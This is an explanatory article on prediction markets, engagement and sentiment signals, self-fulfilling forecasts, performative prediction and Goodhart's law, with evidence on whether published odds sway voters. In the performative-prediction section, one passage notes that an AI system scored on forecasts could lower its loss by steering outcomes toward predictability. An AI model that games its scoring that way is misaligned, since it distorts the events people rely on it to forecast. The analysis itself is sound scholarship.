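# Content producers optimizing against live public forecasts and sentiment signals

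## Live public signals and the content made in response

On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a quarterly call with investors by reading out five terms: Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the terms were part of an $84,000 betting market on which words would come up during the call. DL News reported that Armstrong had been watching the odds and told listeners so.

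Those odds are a live public signal, a continuously updated number that anyone, or at least a content producer, can watch while working. Other examples are the click counts on a newsroom's screen and the scores that software gives to the mood of news about a company. Publishers, political campaigns and companies can write with such numbers in view, and developers can train AI systems on them. What these producers publish may then change the number. Sometimes it also changes the event the number is about, as it did on the Coinbase call.

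### Prediction markets

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling* describes two of the largest. Kalshi is a New York company supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar contracts. Polymarket's customers trade in cryptocurrency, and its main platform operates outside US jurisdiction.

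The law firm Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* gives the example of a contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall on New York City on a certain day. A trader buys the Yes side for 75 cents. If 10 inches fall, the contract pays $1 and the trader makes 25 cents before fees. If only 7 inches fall, the trader loses the 75 cents and the $1 goes to whoever holds the No side.

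Prices run from 1 cent to 99 cents, and Robinhood's *How event contracts work*, a guide for customers of the brokerage app, equates the price with the market's implied probability, so that 62 cents means 62%. The reason lies in the arithmetic of the bet. Let *p* be the price in dollars and *q* the chance that a trader gives the event. A Yes contract gains 1 − *p* with probability *q* and loses *p* with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected profit is

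*q*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*p* = *q* − *p*.

Traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies expect to make money by buying Yes, while those who think it is less likely expect to make money by buying No. Their orders move the price until the two sides balance.

*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reviews work by the economist Charles Manski showing that a market price does not determine traders' average belief when their beliefs or appetites for risk differ. Kalshi overstates this link in *How are prices determined?*, which describes prices as accurately reflecting the participants' consensus opinion. Suppose ten traders have $100 each. Six think an event has a 65% chance and four think it has a 10% chance, so their average belief is 43%. At a price of 60 cents, the first six can spend their $600 on 1,000 Yes contracts, and the other four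 can spend their $400 on 1,000 No contracts at 40 cents each. Every Yes contract then has a matching No, and the market displays a 60% chance.

The price of a prediction-market contract does not always match how often such events happen. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million Kalshi trades on sports results. Prices matched results well in the middle of a contract's life but stopped matching them as the contract neared its end. A "market-implied probability" is therefore best read as what the price would mean if it were a probability.

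Each market's rules name a resolution source, the publication or record used to determine what happened and who collects. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* lists Kalshi's usual sources: the official measurement at a specified station for weather, the government's data release for economic figures, and the league or a major news outlet for sports. Kalshi's staff make the decision. Armstrong's case involved a mention market, which is a prediction market on whether a person will say a given word at a given event. Settling that kind of market means checking the speech itself.

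Trading on prediction markets has grown quickly. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule, puts trading on CFTC-registered exchanges at more than $25 billion in 2025. Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026). Nearly half of that was in parlays, bets that pay only if several events all happen.

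### Engagement metrics and sentiment scores

An engagement metric measures audience reactions, such as clicks, shares, comments or time spent. The most familiar is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times an item appeared on screen. If a site shows a headline 20,000 times and 600 people click, the CTR is 3%. Many publishers also run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of an item to randomly chosen groups and compare the responses. An editor can then learn within an hour which of two headlines draws more readers.

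A sentiment score is a number that software computes from text to measure how favourable the text is. The simplest programs use word lists. In the sentence "Revenue was strong, but losses in lending and weak demand hurt margins", a typical list would mark "strong" as positive and "losses", "weak" and "hurt" as negative. One common formula subtracts the number of negative words from the number of positive ones and divides by the total of both, which here gives (1 − 3)/(1 + 3), or −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. This crude method will count "Losses narrowed" as bad, although it is good news for a company. Other programs therefore use a model trained on thousands of human-labelled examples, or a large language model, both of which can take account of the whole sentence.

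The software produces a live signal by scoring each new text as it appears and combining the scores from the last hour or day. The cryptocurrency news site Basis Desk, which publishes AI-generated articles, displays one such figure at the top of its pages. Its article *CFTC Halts Kalshi Trump Word Prediction Markets* (2026) carried a "bearish" tag and appeared below a "news mood" of 21% bullish, the share of optimistic items over the previous 24 hours. Such a figure measures what writers have published, and readers may learn little from it about what investors think.

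### How these numbers differ from a poll

These numbers all work quite differently from opinion polls, the older tool for measuring public opinion, though they are easy to mistake for such a measure.

| Signal | Who produces it | How fast it updates | Who can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A polling organisation, from a sample it selects | With each new survey, over days or weeks | The people in the sample, by answering differently |
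| Market price | Traders who choose to bet | With each trade, at nearly all hours | Anyone with money to trade, or with news that traders believe |
| Engagement metric | A publisher or platform that logs its audience's reactions | Within seconds or minutes | Readers, automated accounts, and whoever writes or places the item |
| Sentiment score | Whoever runs the software and picks the texts | As each new text arrives | Anyone whose writing the software reads |

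Polls and prediction markets measure different things. Christopher Wlezien, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told Undark that comparing them means comparing "a forecasting device with a preference-registering device". Before the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket had Donald Trump ahead of Kamala Harris by 58 to 42. Those numbers would have indicated a landslide in a poll, but as prices they meant only that Trump was somewhat more likely than not to win, which is compatible with the close race that the polls showed.

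Pollsters try to find a sample that resembles the public, and report a margin of error. A prediction market shows a single probability, and CJR's *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026) points out that journalists have no real way to audit the reasons behind the price. The traders are anonymous and self-selected. The economists David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi analyzed nearly 300,000 transactions made on Intrade, a former Irish prediction market, during the 2012 US election. According to Undark, the traders were mostly young and male, and prices leaned toward the views of those with the most money. One trader placed a third of all the bets on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million in two weeks.

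*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that larger trades in Kalshi's political markets went with more compressed prices, meaning prices too close to 50%. The opposite would be likely if people who bet large sums knew more and so improved the price. The finding does not prove that rich traders are ill-informed, but a lot of money behind a political price is not enough reason to assume the price is sound.

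### The loop and its four forms

A producer watches a signal and decides what to publish. The content reaches an audience, whose members click, trade, vote or write something of their own, or else it acts on the event that the signal is about. The signal moves, and the producer sees the new number. In short:

signal → producer → content → audience or event → signal

Content made in response to a signal forms a feedback loop with it only if people read the content and then do something that the signal registers. Social scientists use a broader term, reflexivity, for the two-way relation in which beliefs about a situation change the situation they describe.

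Loops differ in what the signal has to do with the content, and four cases need separate names.

- Signal as target: the producer shapes content to raise a number that counts reactions to that content or grades it. A newsroom does this when it rewrites a headline until more people click, and so does a company that edits its earnings statement until a sentiment program rates it higher. The number is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of the thing that the producer or the audience really wants.
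- Signal as subject: the content reports the number, as when a broadcaster announces that a candidate's odds have fallen to 40%. CNN and CNBC are among the news organisations that have agreed to partnerships with prediction markets. The producer need not care which way the number goes next.
- Content meant to move the signal: the producer publishes in order to change a number that sums up other people's beliefs or moods about something else, such as a candidate's chances. What the producer publishes may be true or false.
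- Content that decides the signal: the words themselves settle the question that the number is about. When Armstrong said "Web3", the bet on "Web3" was over.

Mention markets are the clearest example of the last case. Their traders often spend hours studying how a person talks, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* (2026). The speaker can still prove them wrong with one word. A piece of content can also fit more than one description. For example, a television host who reads out the odds that she will say "recession" is discussing the signal and also deciding its outcome by saying the word.

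### Three hard cases

An editor notices that almost nobody has opened a long report on the city's sewer budget, and takes it off the front page. This is a loop, because the click count has changed the content and the replacement will change the next click count. Whether the click count is also her target depends on her reasons. She may have concluded that readers got the news elsewhere last week, or she may simply want a busier page. An outsider can't tell which from one decision, but might be able to from a long run of them. If she removes every story with few readers, however important, she is selecting for clicks, even if she doesn't believe she is.

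A campaign emails its supporters that its candidate has climbed to 62% on a prediction market and asks for money. The email is about the signal, but if the campaign wants donations and is indifferent to the price, the email is not meant to move the signal, even if the donations help the candidate and the price rises later. If the campaign publicises the odds so that traders will bid them up further, the email is meant to move the signal. In practice a campaign may well want both, and its email will look the same either way.

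The weather forecaster's case is simpler. Suppose she sees the snow contract trading at 75 cents and raises her forecast from 70% to 80% in response. Traders read the forecast and buy, and the price goes up. She and the traders can mislead one another like this all afternoon, but the feedback loop affects only the price, not the weather, and the next day the station's reading will show who was wrong. With an election or a speech, the content may help bring about the result it predicted, so the result isn't guaranteed to be an independent check on the forecast.

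### Responsiveness, manipulation and insider trading

Acting on a signal is often good service. A local newspaper whose search log shows hundreds of readers looking for news of school closures ought to assign the story. But it matters whether the producer treats the number as evidence of what readers want or as the goal itself, and editors watching the same count can differ on this. If a popular headline turned out to have drawn its clicks by misleading people, an editor who is responsive to readers would be dismayed, while one who only wanted the clicks would use it again.

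Manipulation is a narrower category than content meant to move a signal. An honest reporter, for example, may know that a scoop will move a price. The CFTC's first manipulation case in a prediction market concerned George Santos, a former US congressman, and a contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address in February 2026. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026), Santos bought Yes contracts, asked his followers on X whether he should wear a serious suit or "a bedazzled one", and sold at a profit after the price jumped. He later bet on No and posted that he was watching the speech from an airport. The CFTC found that he had traded on an event he could influence and had made misleading statements to move the price. He gave up about $17,500 in profits and paid a penalty of the same size. His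 posts did not themselves settle the bet, because the contract was on his attendance.

In law, insider trading is the misuse of confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it, and it requires no change in content. Gabriel Perez, a White House teleprompter operator, could see Trump's speeches in advance. Binkley (2026), in *Former White House teleprompter operator must turn over more than $100,000*, reports that Perez made $107,500 by betting on the words in them. The speeches could have been the same if he had never bet. Santos was free of this charge because the travel plans were his own. Akin Gump adds that an aide who had learned of his cancelled flight and traded on it could have faced an insider-trading charge.

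Kalshi's rules go further than the law. They forbid anyone with any influence over an event, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence", to trade on it. That would bar a chief executive from betting on his own words, but not from saying them in response to the market, because the rule covers only trades. The CFTC has since turned to the contracts themselves. In November 2026, Kalshi halted its markets on what Trump would say after the agency ordered a stay, pending further proceedings on how open such contracts are to manipulation, according to Reuters' *Kalshi suspends Trump speech wagers on US regulatory order* (2026).

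## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike a forecast of snow, a forecast about people can change what happens, because people can read it and respond. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that this made accurate economic forecasting impossible. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued that any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that would alter the outcome it was meant to predict.

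Later economists showed that a forecast can survive the reaction to it. Sometimes, though, it survives only because it produced the result it predicted.

### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton named this second possibility in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and illustrated it with an imaginary bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it isn't. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the queue alarms other depositors. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the Last National fails within two days.

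Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes it true. If the bank in his example had been about to fail anyway, the rumour of its insolvency would merely have been correct. Merton could stipulate that the bank was sound because the example was hypothetical. An investigator who reaches a real bank after a run finds that it is insolvent and that somebody predicted this, which doesn't show whether the prediction caused the failure. Merton called the result a "reign of error", since the prophet can cite events as proof of having been right all along.

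Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination, where he had some evidence about the direction of causation. White union members kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of other jobs, many of those workers then had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike. Merton observed that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers.

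In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it doesn't come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes both kinds in hospitals. When a program gives a patient a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies as predicted. If another program gives a high chance that a discharged patient will soon return, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home. A manager who only compared predictions with outcomes would rate the first program above the second.

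### When a public forecast can be right

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which change nothing because nobody else sees them, from public ones, and examines when a public prediction can still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts that year. A forecast might draw voters to the leader, which he called a bandwagon effect, or to the candidate who was behind, which he called an underdog effect.

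Let *f*(*p*) be the true chance of an event once the forecast *p* is public. The forecast is self-consistent if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning that it is still correct after people react to it. Such a *p* is called a fixed point of *f*.

With a bandwagon effect, a candidate's true chance of winning might be *f*(*p*) = 0.4 + 0.3*p*, where *p* is the published forecast, so each extra ten points in the forecast add three points to the true chance. The only self-consistent forecast solves *p* = 0.4 + 0.3*p*, which gives about 57%. If voters favour the underdog instead, with *f*(*p*) = 0.7 − 0.4*p*, the only self-consistent forecast is 50%.

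A stronger bandwagon effect can produce several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose donors and volunteers abandon a candidate whose published chance of winning is below 30% and flock to one whose chance is above 70%. Let *f*(*p*), the candidate's actual chance when the published chance is *p*, be 0.1 below *p* = 0.3, 0.9 above *p* = 0.7, and 2*p* − 0.5 in between. This S-shaped reaction has three self-consistent forecasts, 10%, 50% and 90%.

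The table shows what happens if a forecaster learns the true chance resulting from each forecast and publishes it as the next forecast.

| Reaction | First forecast | Second | Third | Fourth | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 + 0.3*p* | 40% | 52% | 55.6% | 56.7% | 57.1% |
| 0.7 − 0.4*p* | 70% | 42% | 53.2% | 48.7% | 50% |
| S-shaped | 48% | 46% | 42% | 34% | 10% |
| S-shaped | 52% | 54% | 58% | 66% | 90% |
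| 1 − *p* | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | It never settles |

In the last row, a forecast of 50% would be correct, but a forecaster who keeps adjusting to the latest result will never reach it. In the S-shaped rows, a four-point difference at the start determines whether the candidate ends up almost certain to lose or almost certain to win. These reactions are invented, and how strongly real voters respond to published odds has to be measured.

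A forecaster whose forecasts affect the outcome can't tell from her own results that a different forecast would have been just as accurate. Suppose a hundred towns hold similar elections with the S-shaped reaction, and she publishes 10% in every one. The candidate wins in about ten towns, and her record looks perfect. If she had published 90% instead, the candidate would have won in about ninety, and her record would have looked just as good.

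### Why jumps matter

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that a self-consistent forecast exists if the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast. For a single probability, let *f*(*p*) be the chance of the event after a forecast of *p* is published. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, *f*(*p*) is at least *p* when *p* = 0 and at most *p* when *p* = 1. If *f* is continuous, *f*(*p*) must therefore equal *p* for some *p* from 0 to 1. For several quantities, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

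If the reaction to a forecast jumps, the graph of the true chance *f*(*p*) against the published forecast *p* can skip over the line *f*(*p*) = *p*, so that no published forecast is accurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an example: *f*(*p*) = *p* + 0.01 when *p* is at most 0.5, and *p* − 0.01 when it is higher. The true chance is 51% if the forecast is 50%, and 50% if the forecast is 51%. Every forecast is wrong by one percentage point. Such jumps occur in practice. Some American schools give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a student gets help.

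In a 1998 letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John D. Barrow raised a more basic objection, that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was right about forecasts that name one action. A contrarian votes for B if told she will vote for A, and for A if told she will vote for B, so either forecast is wrong. *Fixed points and free will*, a forum post, avoids this problem by letting both the forecast and the response be probabilities. If the forecast gives a probability *p* that the contrarian will vote for A, and she then does so with probability 1 − *p*, a forecast of 50% is correct.

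The theorem requires people's response to the forecast to be continuous. Suppose one voter decides the election, and she votes for A whenever A's published chance of winning is below 50% and for B otherwise. Then no published chance can be accurate. In a large electorate, people have different cutoffs, so their individual jumps tend to average out to a smooth curve. The theorem is less likely to apply when one official or one big donor acts on a cutoff.

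### What the forecaster has to know

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are those of private prediction, so a forecaster who could get the answer right in secret could also get it right in public. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that this assumes the forecaster knows a great deal. She has to know the whole reaction to her forecast, including how many people will believe it, because the forecast that would come true once published is different for each level of belief.

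If voters in the bandwagon example respond only half as strongly as she expects, then *f*(*p*) = 0.4 + 0.15*p* and the self-consistent forecast falls to about 47%. If she publishes 57%, the true chance is just under 49%, so in a two-way race she has named the wrong favourite.

*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) analyses forecasters who want to minimise their squared error while a policymaker acts on what they publish. If they know exactly how the policymaker will react, they can correct for it in full. If they are unsure, their best forecast is generally biased, meaning wrong on average. A forecast that provokes a larger reaction also makes the outcome more uncertain, so it can be worth shading the number toward one that provokes less.

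*Forecasting with Feedback* assumes that a correct public prediction exists. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This can happen even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

Palacio-Vera's own model gives more reason for optimism. It divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Both revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits in the group, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker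 and believes her completely, she can be right in public even where no correct private forecast exists, because everyone then does what she predicts. Her main problem in that case is getting people to believe her. The model also implies that forecasters who knew exactly how far people trusted them could privately hold a correct forecast while publishing a false one.

### Soros on markets

In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), the fund manager George Soros made a broader claim about reflexivity in financial markets. He argued that traders' views of a situation are always partly mistaken, and that traders change the situation by acting on those views. A share price can therefore change a company's underlying condition as well as reflect it, accurately or not, and so make a mistaken view look correct for a time.

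One of his examples was the boom in American conglomerates in the 1960s, and some invented figures show how it worked. A company has a million shares and earns $1 million a year, or $1 a share. Investors expect fast growth, so the shares trade at $40. The company buys a dull business that also earns $1 million, for $10 million, and pays with 250,000 new shares. It now earns $2 million on 1.25 million shares, or $1.60 a share, a rise of 60%, although neither business earns more than before. If investors take this as the growth they expected, the share price rises and a similar purchase takes fewer new shares. When they begin to doubt the growth, the price falls and the purchases stop, so earnings per share stop growing too.

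This is a persuasive description of that boom, but as a general theory it is too loose to test. It allows price moves to reinforce or correct themselves, but doesn't specify in advance which will happen, how strongly or when. A boom, a crash and a quiet year in which traders' mistakes happened to be small would all fit it. Soros replied that human thinking makes social events inherently uncertain, so nobody should hold theories about them to the standards of physics. That may explain why a reflexive theory predicts badly, but it gives no reason to prefer the theory to a rival.

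A testable version would need something like *f*(*p*), such as an estimate of how much a 10% rise in a share price adds to a company's earnings per share. Researchers could then check whether booms occur where this effect is large and die out where it is small.

### Performative prediction

In 2020 Perdomo and three colleagues applied the older theory to machine learning, where a model may make separate predictions about thousands of people. They called the subject performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance carries out an act, as "I apologize" does.

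Developers normally choose a model's parameters, θ, to minimize its average error, or loss, on a fixed dataset. In performative prediction, the data depend on the model. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) denotes the data that appear once the bank has put model θ to use, and Risk(θ, D) denotes the model's average loss on data D. The relevant measure is the performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is the model's average loss on the data it induces.

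There are two ways for a model to be the best:

- It is performatively stable if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every rival θ′. No rival does better on the data that the current model produced.
- It is performatively optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every rival θ′. Here each rival faces the data that it would have produced itself.

The bank can check stability from its own records, but checking optimality would require knowing how borrowers would have behaved under every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

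The first bandwagon example shows how the two can differ. Score the forecast by its squared error, (*y* − *p*)², where *y* is 1 if the candidate wins and 0 if not. The expected loss is

*f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)) + (*f*(*p*) − *p*)².

The first part is small when the result is easy to call, and the second is small when the forecast is close to the true chance. At the stable forecast of 57.1%, the second part is zero and the total loss is 0.2449. Publishing 62.5% lifts the true chance to only 58.75%, so the forecast is almost four points too high. Yet the loss falls to 0.2438, the lowest possible, because the result has become slightly easier to call.

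A forecaster can lower her loss by fitting her forecast to the world as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by changing the world so that it is easier to predict, which they call steering. On the old electorate, 62.5% would be a worse forecast than 57.1%, so its whole advantage comes from steering. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* discusses how the same incentive could affect AI systems that developers score on forecasts people act on.

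### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. They put a model to use, collect the new data, fit another model and repeat. Perdomo and his colleagues proved in 2020 that this leads to a single stable model if three quantities are in the right proportion:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
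- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in the data.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as the parameters change. A large γ means that one model is clearly the best for any given data.

Retraining converges if ε < γ/β. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

For a single forecast with squared error, β and γ are equal, and the condition is that the slope of *f* must stay below 1 in size. With the bandwagon's slope of 0.3, the gaps in the table are 17.1, 5.1, 1.5 and 0.5 points, each about 0.3 times the one before. For 1 − *p*, the slope is exactly 1 in size, and the forecasts go back and forth forever. The S-shaped reaction has a slope of 2 in the middle. Retraining can still settle on a forecast, but which one depends on the starting point.

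### Calibrated and useless

In a 2025 paper, Perdomo dropped the requirement that reactions be smooth. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react, provided that the forecasts affect only the outcome and the outcome stays within a known range. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The forecasts can also be calibrated within many chosen groups, such as patients of a certain age.

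The proof uses algorithms designed for a hostile opponent. In each round the forecaster commits to a forecasting rule, and the opponent sees it before choosing what happens. Certain algorithms keep the forecaster's accumulated calibration error small relative to the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. A public that reacts to forecasts can't cause more error than an opponent who is trying to make her wrong. After *n* rounds she has *n* rules and picks one at random for each new forecast. The remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to about a tenth.

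In Perdomo's earlier example, the forecaster can handle the jump at 50% by choosing at random, with equal probability, between publishing 50% and publishing very slightly more than 50%. The event happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and about 49% of the time after the second, which averages to 50%. The forecaster therefore passes any test that treats nearly identical forecasts alike.

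These forecasts explain none of the variance in the outcome, because they are nearly the same every time. Their expected squared error is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for a coin toss. Publishing 0% would have made the true chance 1%, and publishing 100% would have made it 99%. In either case the expected squared error would have been 0.01.

Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer outcomes as well as match them. This is right if accuracy is the only goal, but accuracy gives no reason to forecast 0% rather than 100%, and the two forecasts lead to opposite outcomes. If the event is a bank failure, depositors will care which one the forecaster picks. Perdomo proposes rethinking the goals of prediction and building them into the loss function, but then somebody has to decide which outcome to aim for.

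### The power to steer

A forecaster can influence people only to the extent that they respond to its forecasts. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of this influence for a company that runs a prediction system. The company's performative power is the largest average change it could cause in its users with any rule available to it.

The running example is a video platform such as YouTube or Twitch. The platform trains a model to predict how long each viewer will watch each channel, and recommends channels accordingly. Video makers who want a better ranking adjust the length, type or description of their videos to suit the model. Suppose a new ranking rule would lead four of them to lengthen their videos by 6, 4, 2 and 0 minutes, an average of 3 minutes. If no other rule would cause a larger average change, the platform's performative power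 over video length is 3 minutes. The same definition works for viewers, with the change measured in hours spent watching a particular kind of video.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a company's gain from steering people has an upper limit proportional to its power to influence them. A platform that can barely influence its video makers would therefore gain little by steering them instead of just learning from past data. A powerful platform may profit by rewarding videos whose audiences are easy to predict, even if viewers don't like those videos better.

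In one theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, while competition between two companies with interchangeable services can reduce the power of both to zero. The second result depends on people being able to switch freely. A video maker with a million subscribers on one platform can't easily take them to another, so a rival would probably reduce the platform's power by much less.

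### Goodhart's law

Padding a ten-minute video to fifteen minutes to raise its ranking is also an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Watch time was a fair proxy for how much people liked a video until video makers began trying to increase it. Another of their examples is a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books in a home to predict a child's success at school. The purchase raises the child's predicted success even if the child never opens the books.

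Performative prediction includes cases like these, but it doesn't require anyone to aim at a measure. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest road away from a concert. So many drivers take the road that it becomes congested and is no longer the fastest. None of them was trying to influence the app's estimate. They all wanted a short drive home, which is what the estimate was meant to measure. Goodhart's law, in turn, doesn't require a forecast. A newsroom that rewrites headlines to get more clicks can make the click count unreliable as a guide to what readers value.

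The two problems also need different remedies. The platform could discourage padding by keeping its ranking rule secret or choosing a measure that is harder to inflate. Neither would help the drivers, because even a perfectly accurate estimate of current traffic would send them all down the same road unless the app allowed for how many would follow its advice.

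## Whether published odds change how voters and donors act

A campaign that lifts its candidate's odds from 40% to 60% gains nothing unless the change leads someone to vote, give money or leave the race. The depositors in Merton's bank reacted to a rumour because their savings were at stake, but a voter who sees the odds on television has much less reason to act. Most research on this question concerns polls and statistical forecasts, which resemble market odds but don't come from betting.

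### Win probabilities and turnout

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, studied forecasts like those that gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning in 2016. They start from an old model of turnout, in which a person votes if

*PB* + *D* > *C*.

Here *P* is the person's chance of casting the deciding vote, *B* is the benefit to them if their side wins, *D* is the value they place on voting as a duty, and *C* is the time and trouble of voting. In a large election *P* is close to zero, but people may feel that their vote could matter if the race looks close, and a forecast that gives one side a 90% chance of winning could remove that feeling.

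In the first experiment, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel read about an invented Senate race in which candidate A shared their views. Some saw A's projected share of the vote, from 45% to 55%. Others saw A's chance of winning, from 13% to 87%, and a third group saw both. People drew different conclusions from a 55% share and an 87% chance, though the two were meant to describe the same race.

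| What respondents read about A | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who read "87%" expected a landslide. Few simply mistook the win probability for the vote share, since only 8.6% of those who saw just a win probability gave that figure, to within a point, as the vote share. But 38% of all respondents gave identical answers to the questions about win probability and vote share, which suggests that many didn't clearly understand the difference.

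About 93% of respondents in every group said they would vote. Saying so takes no effort, so the second experiment charged people to vote. In each of five rounds, 1,171 players joined a team and could pay $1 to vote for it. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw their team's vote share and chance of winning, both drawn at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance of winning was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points from 50%.

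Vote shares had no detectable effect, but players may still have responded to them. The estimated effect per point was similar to that of win probabilities (0.13 against 0.17) but much less certain, and the shares only ranged from 40% to 60%. Win probabilities may discourage voting mainly because they range much further from 50%.

Players seem to have considered roughly whether there was still a contest, and did not calculate their chance of deciding the result. Winning was worth $4 more than losing, so a $1 vote paid for itself only if it had more than a 25% chance of being decisive. Yet in a follow-up, telling players that their group had about 32 members or about 512 made no difference.

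Lower turnout changes who wins an election only if one side loses a larger share of its voters than the other. Westwood and colleagues found no sign that players in their game reacted differently when their team was ahead than when it was behind. Their suggestion that forecasts may have hurt Clinton therefore depends on the further observations that the websites publishing forecasts had left-leaning audiences and that Democrats were unusually likely to expect an easy win. That is plausible, and Clinton lost Michigan by only 0.2 points, but a game played for a few dollars can't show that forecasts hurt her.

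### Voting after the result is known

France provides evidence from real elections. Its western overseas territories used to vote after television had announced the mainland result from exit polls and early counts. Since 2005 they have voted a day earlier. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares voting in these territories before and after the change. It estimates that knowing the result cut turnout by about 11 percentage points, and that those who still voted were more likely to choose the expected winner.

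This is strong evidence that people react to being told an election is over. The announcements were almost exactly right, though, so voters in effect received a forecast of 100%. An 80% price a week before polling day should have a much smaller effect.

American evidence is weaker even for announced results. Morton and colleagues review studies of West Coast voters who heard the East Coast results before their own polls closed. Studies of the 1964 election found almost no effect, and studies of the 1980 election had mixed results. Field experiments on how close a race looks also had mixed results. Westwood and colleagues report that turnout rose among people told by telephone about polls showing a closer race, but that postcards with a similar message had no effect, though nobody can check whether the recipients read them.

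### Bandwagons

Odds might also change whom people vote for. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 among political groups. When they could see polls, votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls*, a survey experiment, also found a bandwagon effect, which was strongest when a party was gaining.

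Other results are less clear. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies in a referendum. They then gave each person a randomly chosen figure for public support and asked again. Raising that figure from 20% to 80% increased people's own support by about 8 points. Public opinion rarely moves that far, and a more realistic 20-point increase would add 2.7 points.

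The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing of elections. Only the free trade effect was statistically significant. People with firm opinions shifted least, and fewer people had firm opinions on free trade than on the other two issues. By the same reasoning, a bandwagon effect should be more likely in a party primary between little-known candidates than in a general election in which most voters already have a side.

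In an early draft of the study, some respondents saw the probability that a policy would pass, which is closer to market odds, instead of the share of people who supported it. The probabilities had no effect on their views. Together with the voting game, this suggests that odds may affect whether people vote more than whom they vote for. Both results come from artificial settings, so this is only a reasonable guess.

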